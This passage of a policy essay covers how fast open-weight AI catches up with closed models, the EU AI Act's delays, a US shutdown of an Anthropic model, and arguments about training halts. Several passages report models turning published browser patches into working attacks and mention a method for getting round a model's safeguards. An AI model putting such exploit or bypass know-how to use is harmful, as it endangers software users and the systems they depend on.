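AISI tested cyber skills, the AI capability with the most direct route to harm, and reported the results in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks. In one attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because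 it has few such simulations, and a model may stall on them from losing track of a long plan rather than from lacking hacking skill. In similar tests, open models from most of 2025 had trailed closed ones by six to ten months.

GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks later. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, Barry reported that it matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. The two organisations used different tests, so the longer gap in October doesn't show that closed models had moved further ahead since July.

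| Estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by central estimates) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates agree fairly well, given how different the analysts' methods were. Lyptus Research measured the gap by the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, and got 5.7 months, according to The Decoder.

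### Why the true gap is larger

These figures all compare models that outsiders can test. Closed developers sometimes withhold their strongest models for safety or commercial reasons, so the real frontier is ahead of the measured one. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected defenders of important software, and the model has no entry in Epoch AI's list of scores from September. If a company finishes a model three months before releasing it, and an open-weight developer matches it four months after the release, the real gap is seven months.

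Epoch AI gives another reason to expect a larger gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions their developers have not seen, plausibly because their developers tune more heavily to public benchmarks.

Defenders cannot use a model that stays inside the company that made it, so a larger gap gives them time to prepare only if the developer shares the model selectively, as Anthropic did. Participants in its programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar, according to Fasano and colleagues. That figure comes from Anthropic itself and does not show how many of the vulnerabilities were repaired.

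GLM-5.3, which can also build complete working attacks without human help, arrived about five months after Mythos Preview. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had already written in June that open-weight progress made it impossible to limit such abilities to trusted users. That looks right in the long run, but five months is long enough to repair a good deal of software, so a restriction that will eventually fail can still be worth having.

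Analysts also cannot use the measured gap to predict how long the next capability will take to spread, because they can measure the delay only for levels that open-weight models have already reached. AISI warned in July that its measured gap of four to seven months did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps closed models had made in April.

### One capability level, from GPT-5 to an open-weight match

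Epoch AI fixes GPT-5's score at 150, which makes it a convenient marker. The table tracks that level in the version of the index that Epoch AI used in September 2026.

| Release | Model | Access | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Hosted | 150.0 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | Hosted | 150.3 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Hosted | 153.1 |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | Open-weight | 148.2 |
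| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | Hosted | 158.6 |
| 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | Open-weight | 150.9 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | Open-weight | 151.0 |

GLM-5.1 was the first open-weight model to match GPT-5, exactly eight months after GPT-5 was released. The date is a little uncertain because GLM-5.1's score has a 90% interval of 149.3 to 152.0. In the May version of the index, GLM-5.1 scored just below the 150 needed to match GPT-5, and the first open-weight model to pass was Kimi K2.6, released thirteen days after GLM-5.1.

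Eight months is twice Epoch AI's average gap, mostly because Epoch AI starts counting later. It counts from the last day on which the best model was still at the level in question. The frontier hardly moved between August and mid-November 2025, so here that day is 17 November and the gap is less than five months. A government that learns of a dangerous new ability on the day it first appears should count from that day.

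The delay between closed models reaching a capability level and downloadable models matching it varies by level. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with a score of 157.3 and promised to release the weights at the end of that month. Closed models had first passed 156 in early February, so that level took a little under six months to become downloadable.

Until April 2026, OpenAI and the few other companies that hosted comparable models could have removed GPT-5's level of capability from general use only by acting together. Since then, even joint action could not remove it. Providers can withdraw a hosted model, which is an argument that hosted models are safer, but they can control the capability only until somebody publishes an equivalent model.

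### The same capability for less money

Better algorithms and training data reduce the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model to a given level of capability, and better chips reduce the price of each operation. Epoch AI's figures give a rough idea of the effect of better algorithms and data. GPT-4, the best model of March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations and scores 137. A better model therefore needed 38 times less computation after 29 months, a reduction by a factor of between four and five a year.

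This rate could be too low or too high. It doesn't account for the newer model being better, so the reduction in computation needed to match GPT-4 should be larger. But developers often train small models partly on the output of large ones, and the count for the small model omits the computation used for the large one. Two models can also differ for reasons unrelated to progress. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, with an eighth of the estimated computation (Epoch AI puts both scores at about 142). Methods don't improve eightfold in three months, so much of that difference must come from how the two companies work or from errors in the estimates.

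The price of running a model matters more to users than the price of training it. AISI compared open-weight models with the older closed models they had matched, using tasks that both could solve every time. At the developers' advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. Prices reflect profit margins and promotional discounts, so they are an imperfect measure of what the models cost to run, but the 45-fold difference between the second pair is hard to explain by margins alone.

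Eventually a capability can run on a computer that people have at home. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched leading models within a year or less, according to its *Open-weight models*. Its later scores suggest a lag of about a year, sometimes slightly more. The small gpt-oss-20b reached the level of o1-mini, a leading model of September 2024, after eleven months. A 35-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba passed o1, from December 2024, after fourteen months. Another model of the same size, Qwen 3.6, matched Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, after twelve and a half months.

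The largest open-weight models are too big to run on a gaming card. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even if each parameter takes only half a byte, the file fills 1,400 gigabytes, almost sixty times the memory of a 24-gigabyte gaming card. Anybody may download it, but only an organisation with a rack of specialised chips can run it, and everyone else has to rent. Renting it isn't cheap. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests and prices models, put Kimi K3 at $0.94 per task in July, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the best closed models, and $0.32 for GLM-5.2.

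Chips are also scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) informally estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for their output is growing about tenfold. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A shortage limits how many people can use a large model at once and for how long, but it does less to stop a small group with one target, which may need only a few hours of rented computing time. The shortage also matters less as smaller models catch up with larger ones, usually within about a year.

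### Models that improve after release

A model's abilities can change after its developer first publishes it. Developers build a base model by training it on vast amounts of text, then train it further on particular kinds of task, a stage called post-training. They can repeat post-training without rebuilding the base model.

GLM-5.3 is an unusually clear example of improvement without a new base model. Z.ai kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and attributes every gain to post-training, in an announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). In the roughly two months between the releases, the score on Artificial Analysis' index of economically useful tasks rose by 7 points to 60, three points below Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The average cost per task also rose, from $0.44 to $0.68. In January 2025, DeepSeek similarly trained its V3 model to reason at length and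 released the result as DeepSeek-R1. The ECI score rose from 133 to 140 within a month, and an update in May raised it to 142.

People can also get more out of a model without changing its weights. They can give it tools, such as the ability to run code and check its own results, or let it reason for longer. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research tested GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI programming model, on hacking tasks. Raising the limit from two million to ten million tokens (word fragments) per attempt increased the length of the tasks it could handle from 3.1 hours of a human expert's work to 10.5 hours.

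A test on release day therefore gives a minimum for what the model can do. AISI acknowledges that its results probably understate open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to draw out their full capabilities. The provider of a hosted model can test it again when better techniques appear and tighten the safeguards if necessary. Once a model's weights are published, anyone can apply the new techniques to it, and the developer can't add safeguards to existing copies.

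Still, Z.ai and DeepSeek improved their own models, with their own data, staff and chips. Their results show how much unused potential a set of weights can contain, but not how much of it an outsider with a modest budget could bring out. Longer reasoning needs less expertise, but the additional tokens cost money, so gaining capability this way partly cancels the fall in cost.

### From capability to harm

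None of these results measures damage. Even AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so success there doesn't mean the same attack would succeed against a well-run company.

Epoch AI describes a more realistic test. When Firefox's developers fix a flaw, they publish the fix in the browser's source code before users receive the update. Epoch AI reports that in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Models with this ability could make the days between a fix's publication and its delivery more dangerous. The test doesn't show that criminals have used the model this way, or that they would have failed without it.

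Evidence of actual misuse is more limited, and some of it involves closed models. Boko Haram militants in Nigeria have been using mostly closed AI to plan attacks, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A provider could in principle detect and block the militants, which it could not do if they ran a model on their own machines, but evidently no provider had stopped them.

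Defenders gain the same abilities, but people disagree about how much this offsets the danger. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* contrasts this with the view of Papadatos, a critic who calls it overstated because a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change its tactics in a week. The disagreement is mainly about how quickly defenders can fix weaknesses, which probably varies by target. The makers of a browser can send an update to every user within days, while a hospital may depend on equipment whose manufacturer no longer supplies updates.

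To link capability to harm, investigators would need to know which models attackers used and what those models contributed. Researchers could compare people of similar skill attempting the same simulated attack with and without a given model. They could also check whether successful attacks rise beyond the previous trend after a capable open-weight release, and whether the rise is concentrated among organisations that are slow to fix their software. Incident counts alone would be misleading because they include attacks that open-weight models made possible but omit those that failed because a defender had used the same model to find the flaw first.

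## What happens to AI while rules are delayed

The European Union's AI Act shows how much AI advances while governments write rules, because every stage of the law has a public date. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their uses. It bans a few uses and treats others as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and border control. Under the Act's core duties, companies that sell high-risk systems will have to manage the risks, check the quality of their data and confirm that each system complies before they put it on the market. More than five years after the first draft, no company has to comply with these duties yet.

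### The Act's dates and the best models

The table lists the main dates and the highest-scoring model released by each date. All scores come from the version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, because mixing versions would slightly distort the comparison. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* uses a later version, in which GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162 instead of 161.

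| Date | Stage of the AI Act | Highest ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | none (this version starts in 2023) |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the main points | 126.2 (GPT-4) |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 130.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 147.5 (o3-pro) |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the high-risk duties | 153.1 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
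| August 2026 | Original date for most high-risk duties | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |
| December 2027 | New date for stand-alone high-risk systems | – |
| August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI inside regulated products | – |

Before the Act entered into force, the highest score had been rising by about 6 points a year. Legislators had given companies two years to prepare, and at that pace the score would have risen by about 12 points. It rose by 32.5 points, because the first reasoning models appeared six weeks into the period.

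The rules for stand-alone systems will now apply 16 months later than planned. If capability scores keep rising at the recent rate of 14 points a year, they will rise by about 19 points in that time, roughly the difference between o1, from December 2024, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026.

In one respect, these numbers overstate how much the delay matters. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models began on time, and its AI Office started enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The postponed duties concern particular uses, and a crude program that wrongly rejects job applicants does harm whatever its ECI score. A high score also doesn't make a model good at a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch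 AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

The scores don't measure the main drawback of the delay, which is that it gives companies longer to sell systems that the duties may never cover. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. These systems are a little like the CFCs that stayed in old refrigerators after production ended. But AI products seldom go unchanged for long, so the stock of exempt systems should shrink faster than the stock of CFCs in old equipment.

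### What the 2021 draft missed

The Commission's draft classified AI systems by their intended purpose, such as assessing whether an offender is likely to reoffend. That works for a program with one purpose, but a model like GPT-4 can write a poem, a contract or a piece of software. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) points out that the draft didn't define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months after the draft and reached 100 million users in two months, compared with four and a half years for Facebook.

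National governments and the European Parliament proposed additions to the Act in 2022 and 2023, and general-purpose models became one of the hardest subjects in the final weeks of negotiation. Companies lobbied to keep the models out of the Act. The compromise set two levels of requirements. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data, though some requirements are waived for open-weight models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

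GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, about twice the threshold. But the computation needed for a given capability falls every year, so a fixed threshold misses more and more of the models its drafters meant to cover. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the threshold, yet it scores more than 13 points above GPT-4. The Commission can change the threshold and can designate a model that falls below it. Legislators had evidently learned from the first draft that they needed a way to correct the text without starting again.

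If the EU had passed the draft within a year, the law would have had no rules for the models that came to matter most, and the EU would have had to start amending it almost at once.

### Why the high-risk duties slipped

The Act tells companies what to achieve and leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies. The standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for checking compliance were all late, which made the Act more burdensome than legislators had expected, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postponed the high-risk duties. The law firm Cobalt adds that the Commission had not finished its own guidelines.

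Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, defended the longer deadlines as a source of legal certainty in a statement in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. He has a point, because nobody gains much from a duty that companies don't know how to fulfil. But the amendment entered into force only on 27 July 2026, six days before the date it replaced, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). By then, companies that had prepared on time had already spent money that their slower competitors could put off spending.

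The amendment also shows that the EU can legislate quickly. The Omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, while the original Act took 39.

### A ban in under a year

The Omnibus added a new ban as well as the delay. Early in 2026, people around the world were outraged that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing nude images of real people without their consent (Brussels Signal, *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules*, 2026). The Commission's November 2025 proposal had not covered such images. National governments and Parliament each added a ban to their negotiating positions in March (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

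The ban covers apps designed for "nudification" and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It also covers other systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the forbidden material if their providers haven't taken reasonable precautions, such as filtering requests or training the model to refuse. Providers may still develop models that can generate realistic images. A business or public body also breaks the ban if it deliberately uses a lawful model to make the forbidden material.

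The same institutions passed the ban and the postponement in the same law, so slow institutions cannot explain the difference. The ban was a different kind of rule. It could apply without a finished technical standard or a network of inspectors, because providers only need to take precautions that work and match current good practice. Legislators could also see who was suffering and add the ban to a bill already under consideration. Few people wanted to defend the apps. Recruitment software, by contrast, has legitimate users, and rejected applicants can't easily tell when a biased ranking has harmed them.

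The ban looks less quick when measured from the first warning, more than seven years earlier. In June 2019, an app called DeepNude attracted wide attention for turning photographs of women into fake nudes. Its maker withdrew it within days, but copies kept circulating. Legislators acted fast once the images had become a scandal, but many people had already suffered by then.

The ban also cannot cover every downloaded copy of an image model. The Act doesn't apply to private, non-professional use, so someone who runs such a model at home falls under criminal law instead.

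### A shutdown within hours

The United States responded far more quickly. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government order to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models: Claude Fable 5, which had been available for three days, and the more tightly controlled Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check every user, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), so it moved that day to disable both models for everybody.

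Officials used their existing export-control powers, so they needed no new law. They also had to deal with only one company, which ran the models on its own computers.

Whether the order was justified is a separate question. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company believed that officials were worried about a way around the model's safeguards. By its account, a demonstration of this method had found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, but it also supported letting the government block unsafe models, provided that a law set out a fair and transparent procedure based on technical facts.

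The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). If the order was a mistake, the government was able to undo it in under three weeks.

The shutdown barely changed the level of AI capability available to the public. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on the ECI, against 162.5 for Fable 5, a difference well within the margin of error. To lower that level, officials would have had to stop several companies at once. They asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners. OpenAI agreed, but Epoch AI lists the model's public release as 9 July.

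Rapid shutdown also has a political drawback. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American shutdown power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. A government that often uses this power gives foreign customers an incentive to choose models that nobody can switch off.

A company can respond earliest, by restricting a model before it goes on sale, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Epoch AI, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws that June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Disclosing a flaw doesn't fix it, and other models may have found some of these flaws, but the timing suggests that defenders used their head start.

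### The pacing problem

In 2011, the American legal scholar Gary Marchant described how technology changes faster and faster while the law that oversees it does not, so the gap between them widens. Scholars call this the pacing problem. Verfassungsblog notes that governments can narrow this gap by making rules faster or by slowing the development or release of technology. It argues that policymakers dismiss the second option too readily, and suggests preparing an emergency brake for highly capable AI.

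Legislators can speed up changes to rules by letting officials amend them. The European Commission can add new high-risk uses to some parts of the AI Act without another full round of legislation, though Parliament or the national governments can object. This gives elected bodies less say in the details, which is a loss when those details determine who must comply.

Regulators sometimes delay rules deliberately so they can see which inventions survive and what harm they do. Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, calls this part of the lag "planned and constructive". Rules have always followed inventions, and Margan uses the term "pacing problem" only for a lag that has become unreasonable. In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described the danger of waiting. Governments could easily control a technology while it is new, but by the time they know its effects, people depend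 on it and control is expensive.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* criticises the AI Act for taking more than three years while AI advanced rapidly, but also warns that the Act may be premature and tie institutions to rules that don't fit how AI develops. Both criticisms can be true, because a law can come too late for the systems people already use and too early for the ones it tries to anticipate.

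The case for useful caution fits some parts of the AI Act's delay better than others. The full period, from the proposal to December 2027, is about 80 months. Drafting and negotiation took 39 months, during which legislators discovered they had left out general-purpose models. They then gave companies 24 months to prepare. The final 16 months were added because paperwork was unfinished, and nobody has shown that this extra time is teaching regulators much about recruitment software or credit scoring. More staff for the standards bodies, or an earlier start, might have shortened this last delay.

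Collingridge's dilemma also needs some adjustment for hosted models. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, yet the government had it switched off within hours. A hosted model stays technically easy to control however popular it becomes, but controlling it gets harder politically and commercially as hospitals, banks and software companies build it into their work.

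### What a halt to frontier training would leave running

In March 2023 an open letter asked developers to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including many researchers, but no leading developer paused. In October 2025 a second public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports developing it.

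By coincidence, the best ECI score then stayed flat for longer than the pause proposed in the 2023 letter. GPT-4 led for almost a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI finds that no model since has led for as long. It scored 126.2, and Claude 3 Opus, which overtook it at the end of February 2024, scored 126.5. Over the same period, the best open-weight score in Epoch AI's list rose from 110 to 118, which halved the gap to GPT-4. These early models' scores are uncertain by several points, but it is clear enough that open-weight models were catching up.

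The leading companies were training their next models throughout this period, so it wasn't a halt. But it does show that the hazard can grow while the top level of capability stays constant. If a limit were set at the level of today's best model, every developer below it could still catch up, and more people would gain access to that level of capability as developers reached it.

A ban on training wouldn't stop people from using existing models. Downloaded models would keep working, and so would hosted ones unless governments ordered them shut down. Data centres would keep serving customers, and could use their chips to run more copies of a model or let each copy reason for longer. Researchers would still have every published method.

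Work on existing models is the hardest part for a rule to define. Epoch AI's estimates imply that DeepSeek used roughly 6 × 10²³ operations to turn its V3 model into the much more capable R1, less than a fifth of what training V3 had taken. A rule that stopped only very large training runs would not have covered this one. A stricter rule that did would also cover many routine updates, including some that make models safer, unless officials could distinguish those updates from work like R1.

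A halt would stop the next, larger generation of base models. This would be a substantial effect, since developers have repeatedly built larger base models expecting better results.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, accept that limiting training alone would be too weak. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they propose putting all large collections of AI chips under international monitoring and making it illegal to publish research on more powerful methods. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to controls of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect such limits to be very hard to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also worry that confining AI to a few approved organisations would make society more fragile, and would rather strengthen defences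 against attacks that use AI.

### Would hardware pile up during a pause?

Another objection is that a halt would only store up a jump. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a related point in 2023, when he argued that starting sooner would probably mean slower progress later because there would be less of a "compute overhang", computing power that developers could suddenly put to use. Applied to a halt, the argument has five steps:

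1. Chip makers keep producing during the halt, and researchers keep improving their methods.
2. When the halt ends, developers can quickly use the additional chips and better methods for much larger training runs.
3. These runs produce models far more capable than the last ones before the halt.
4. A sudden jump is more dangerous than the same progress in small steps, since people have less time to find problems and adapt.
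5. The time gained during the halt doesn't make up for this danger.

Chips would probably still accumulate during a halt, because companies buy them to run models as well as to train them, and demand for running models has been growing faster than capacity. But part of the growth in the stock comes from developers building ever larger clusters for their next model. A halt that investors expected to last would remove that reason to buy, so the stock would probably grow more slowly than it does now.

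Developers couldn't switch all this hardware to training immediately. Using the chips that serve customers would mean turning paying customers away. A very large training run also takes months and needs engineers who know how to keep it stable. These obstacles would slow the jump but not prevent it.

Training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year, and better methods have cut the amount needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year, according to Epoch AI figures cited by the Centre for Future Generations. The table multiplies 4.5 by 3 for each year to give a rough estimate of the effective size of the largest training run after two years.

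| What grows over the two years | Effective size of the largest run afterwards (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Halt, and neither chips nor methods advance | 1 |
| Halt, only methods advance | 9 |
| Halt, only computing power grows | 20 |
| Halt, both advance at their old rates | about 180 |
| No halt | about 180 |

At worst, the jump returns developers to the level they would have reached anyway. They would end up further ahead only if chips or methods advanced faster during the halt than without one. That seems unlikely, because researchers learn much about methods from the large training runs that the halt would forbid. The argument is therefore only about how suddenly the progress comes.

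A sudden jump in AI capabilities after a pause is a real concern, and nuclear testing offers a partial precedent. Laboratories went on designing weapons during the pause in testing from 1958 to 1961. The Soviet Union then resumed with dozens of tests in a few months, and fallout soon exceeded its 1959 level. Weapons would probably have advanced without the pause too, so this history doesn't show that the pause made matters worse.

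Governments could prevent much of the jump by ending the halt gradually. They might allow training runs twice as large as before, require tests of the resulting models, and raise the limit again only if the results were acceptable. The monitoring that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would also directly address the accumulation of chips. So the argument is strong against a short halt that covers only training and ends on a fixed date, but much weaker against one that also covers chips and ends in steps.

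However, a limit can end gradually only if governments keep to their plan while companies have idle capacity and rivals may be cheating. The EU postponed its deadline for high-risk AI systems six days before it was due, under far less pressure. If a limit collapsed halfway through its phase-out, it would cause the jump its designers had tried to avoid.

People who accept the same facts about chips can still disagree about how useful two more years would be. That time would let standards bodies finish their work, software makers repair flaws that current models can find, and safety researchers study models that stay the same long enough to understand. But the researchers couldn't test their safeguards on more capable models, because those models wouldn't exist yet.

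## What can be undone, and why it matters for timing

People can usually reverse an unnecessary restriction. In June 2026 the US government let Anthropic restore Claude Fable 5 after 18 days. But a mistaken release can be permanent. If Z.ai came to regret publishing GLM-5.3, it could not get back the copies others had downloaded. When to act therefore depends partly on which mistakes people could correct later.

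### Stock, harm, knowledge and institutions

Even for a single hazard, some things are easier to undo than others.

| | CFCs | Nuclear weapons | AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | Gas in the air clears over decades; people can collect what is still in equipment | States can dismantle warheads | Providers can withdraw hosted models, but nobody can recall downloaded ones |
| Harm already done | Ozone recovers, but people who died of skin cancer do not | Deaths from the 1945 bombings and from fallout are permanent | A company can rebuild a hacked network, but stolen data and fake images keep circulating |
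| Knowledge | The chemistry is public, and illicit producers used it after 2012 | Textbook physics will last; practical skill may fade | Published methods will last, and so will downloaded models |
| Institutions | Manufacturers switched to substitutes | Laboratories and military programmes can outlast their original purpose | Businesses come to depend on the models they use |

Deaths attributable to ozone loss cannot be undone, and the total will keep rising while the ozone layer recovers. It will also rise for some time afterwards, because skin cancer develops long after sunburn.

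Institutions can also help reverse a hazard. The fund that governments created in 1990 to help developing countries give up CFCs now pays mainly for replacing HCFCs and HFCs. In November 2026 treaty members gave it $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

### Option value

The 1974 economics papers *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry) explained why a permanent decision needs a stricter test than a temporary one. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

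Suppose a government can keep a forest or clear it permanently for farming. Farmland would be worth $40 million in the first period and $100 million in the second. The forest would be worth $10 million in the first period and, in the second, $200 million if biologists find a valuable medicine there or $20 million if they don't. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the forest's average value in the second period is $110 million. The government will know the result before that period starts.

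| Decision | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the forest now | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Promise never to clear it | 10 | 110 | 120 |
| Wait, then decide | 10 | 150 | 160 |

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which compares clearing the forest now with protecting it permanently, clearing is worth $20 million more. But a government that waits can keep the forest if it turns out to be worth $200 million, or clear it and earn $100 million if not, for an average of $150 million. Waiting gives up $30 million of income in the first period but is still worth $20 million more than clearing now.

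If F is the forest's value in the second period, A is the farmland's value and E stands for the average over the possible outcomes, the option value is

E[max(F, A)] − max(E[F], E[A])

Here it is 150 − 110, or $40 million. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) shows that it is never negative. Intuitively, a government can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

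Waiting is the better choice only if clearing is permanent and the biologists might learn something. If they would discover nothing, waiting would be worth only $120 million, and the government should clear the forest now. If the government could restore a cleared forest instantly and for free, it should also clear now, because it would get $40 million in the first period and an average of $150 million in the second. Even if both conditions hold, the government should clear now despite the option value of waiting if farming is worth more than $60 million in the first period.

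Economists have rarely measured option value in real decisions. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a study of Costa Rican forests found that option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries.

Publishing a model's weights, like clearing the forest, cannot be undone. Z.ai lost little by waiting two weeks, and during that time it could still decide not to publish. A longer delay is worthwhile only if testers are still learning something that could change the decision. It also loses much of its value if another developer publishes an equivalent model in the meantime, a possibility that the forest example leaves out.

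### When the cost of a rule is irreversible

Regulation can be irreversible too. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't get its money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless. The MIT economist Robert Pindyck argued in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998) that such costs are a reason to wait, while lasting damage is a reason to act. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both effects.

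Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, combines them in a numerical example. A policy costs $2 billion and ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton of the pollutant in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and 2% of the pollutant disappears annually. After ten years, the government will learn whether the annual damage from then on is $10 or $30 a ton, which are equally likely. Future costs and benefits are discounted at 4% a year.

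On average the policy would prevent damage worth $2.5 billion, so it passes the ordinary cost-benefit test. But it is slightly better to wait ten years and adopt it only if the damage is high. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Better choice | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| As above | Wait | $87 million |
| Only 1% of the pollutant disappears each year | Act now | $162 million |
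| The government can recover 90% of the cost by ending the policy after ten years | Act now | $98 million |
| Damage turns out to be either $0 or $40 a ton | Wait | $506 million |

The answer changes when about 1.6% of the pollutant disappears each year, an atmospheric lifetime of about 62 years. By coincidence, that falls between the lifetimes of CFC-11 and CFC-12. The costs and damage in the example are invented, so it doesn't show that governments should have waited to restrict CFC-11.

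In the last row, the average damage is the same but the uncertainty is greater. Waiting becomes more attractive because a government that acts now has wasted more money if the pollutant proves harmless. If it proves very harmful, a government that waited can still adopt the policy, having suffered only the damage from ten more years of emissions.

That reasoning fails if ten more years could trigger a catastrophe, and the ozone hole shows that such surprises do happen. Pindyck reviewed studies of climate policy in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (2006) and concluded that research had not settled whether to act quickly on climate change. Several studies that left out catastrophes favoured moving slowly. Studies that included them supported earlier and stricter action if the catastrophe became much more likely as greenhouse gas accumulated, but the catastrophe was mostly assumed rather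 than inferred from evidence.

The choice between acting and waiting depends on whether the damage would last longer than the losses from preventing it, and on how much people will learn before the damage becomes severe. CFC spray cans were an easy case. Cheap alternatives existed in 1975, so a mistaken ban would have cost little and governments could have lifted it, while the gas would have stayed in the air for decades. A long halt to AI training is much harder to judge. Governments could end it at any time, but that would not bring back patients who had died waiting for a treatment that better AI would have found.

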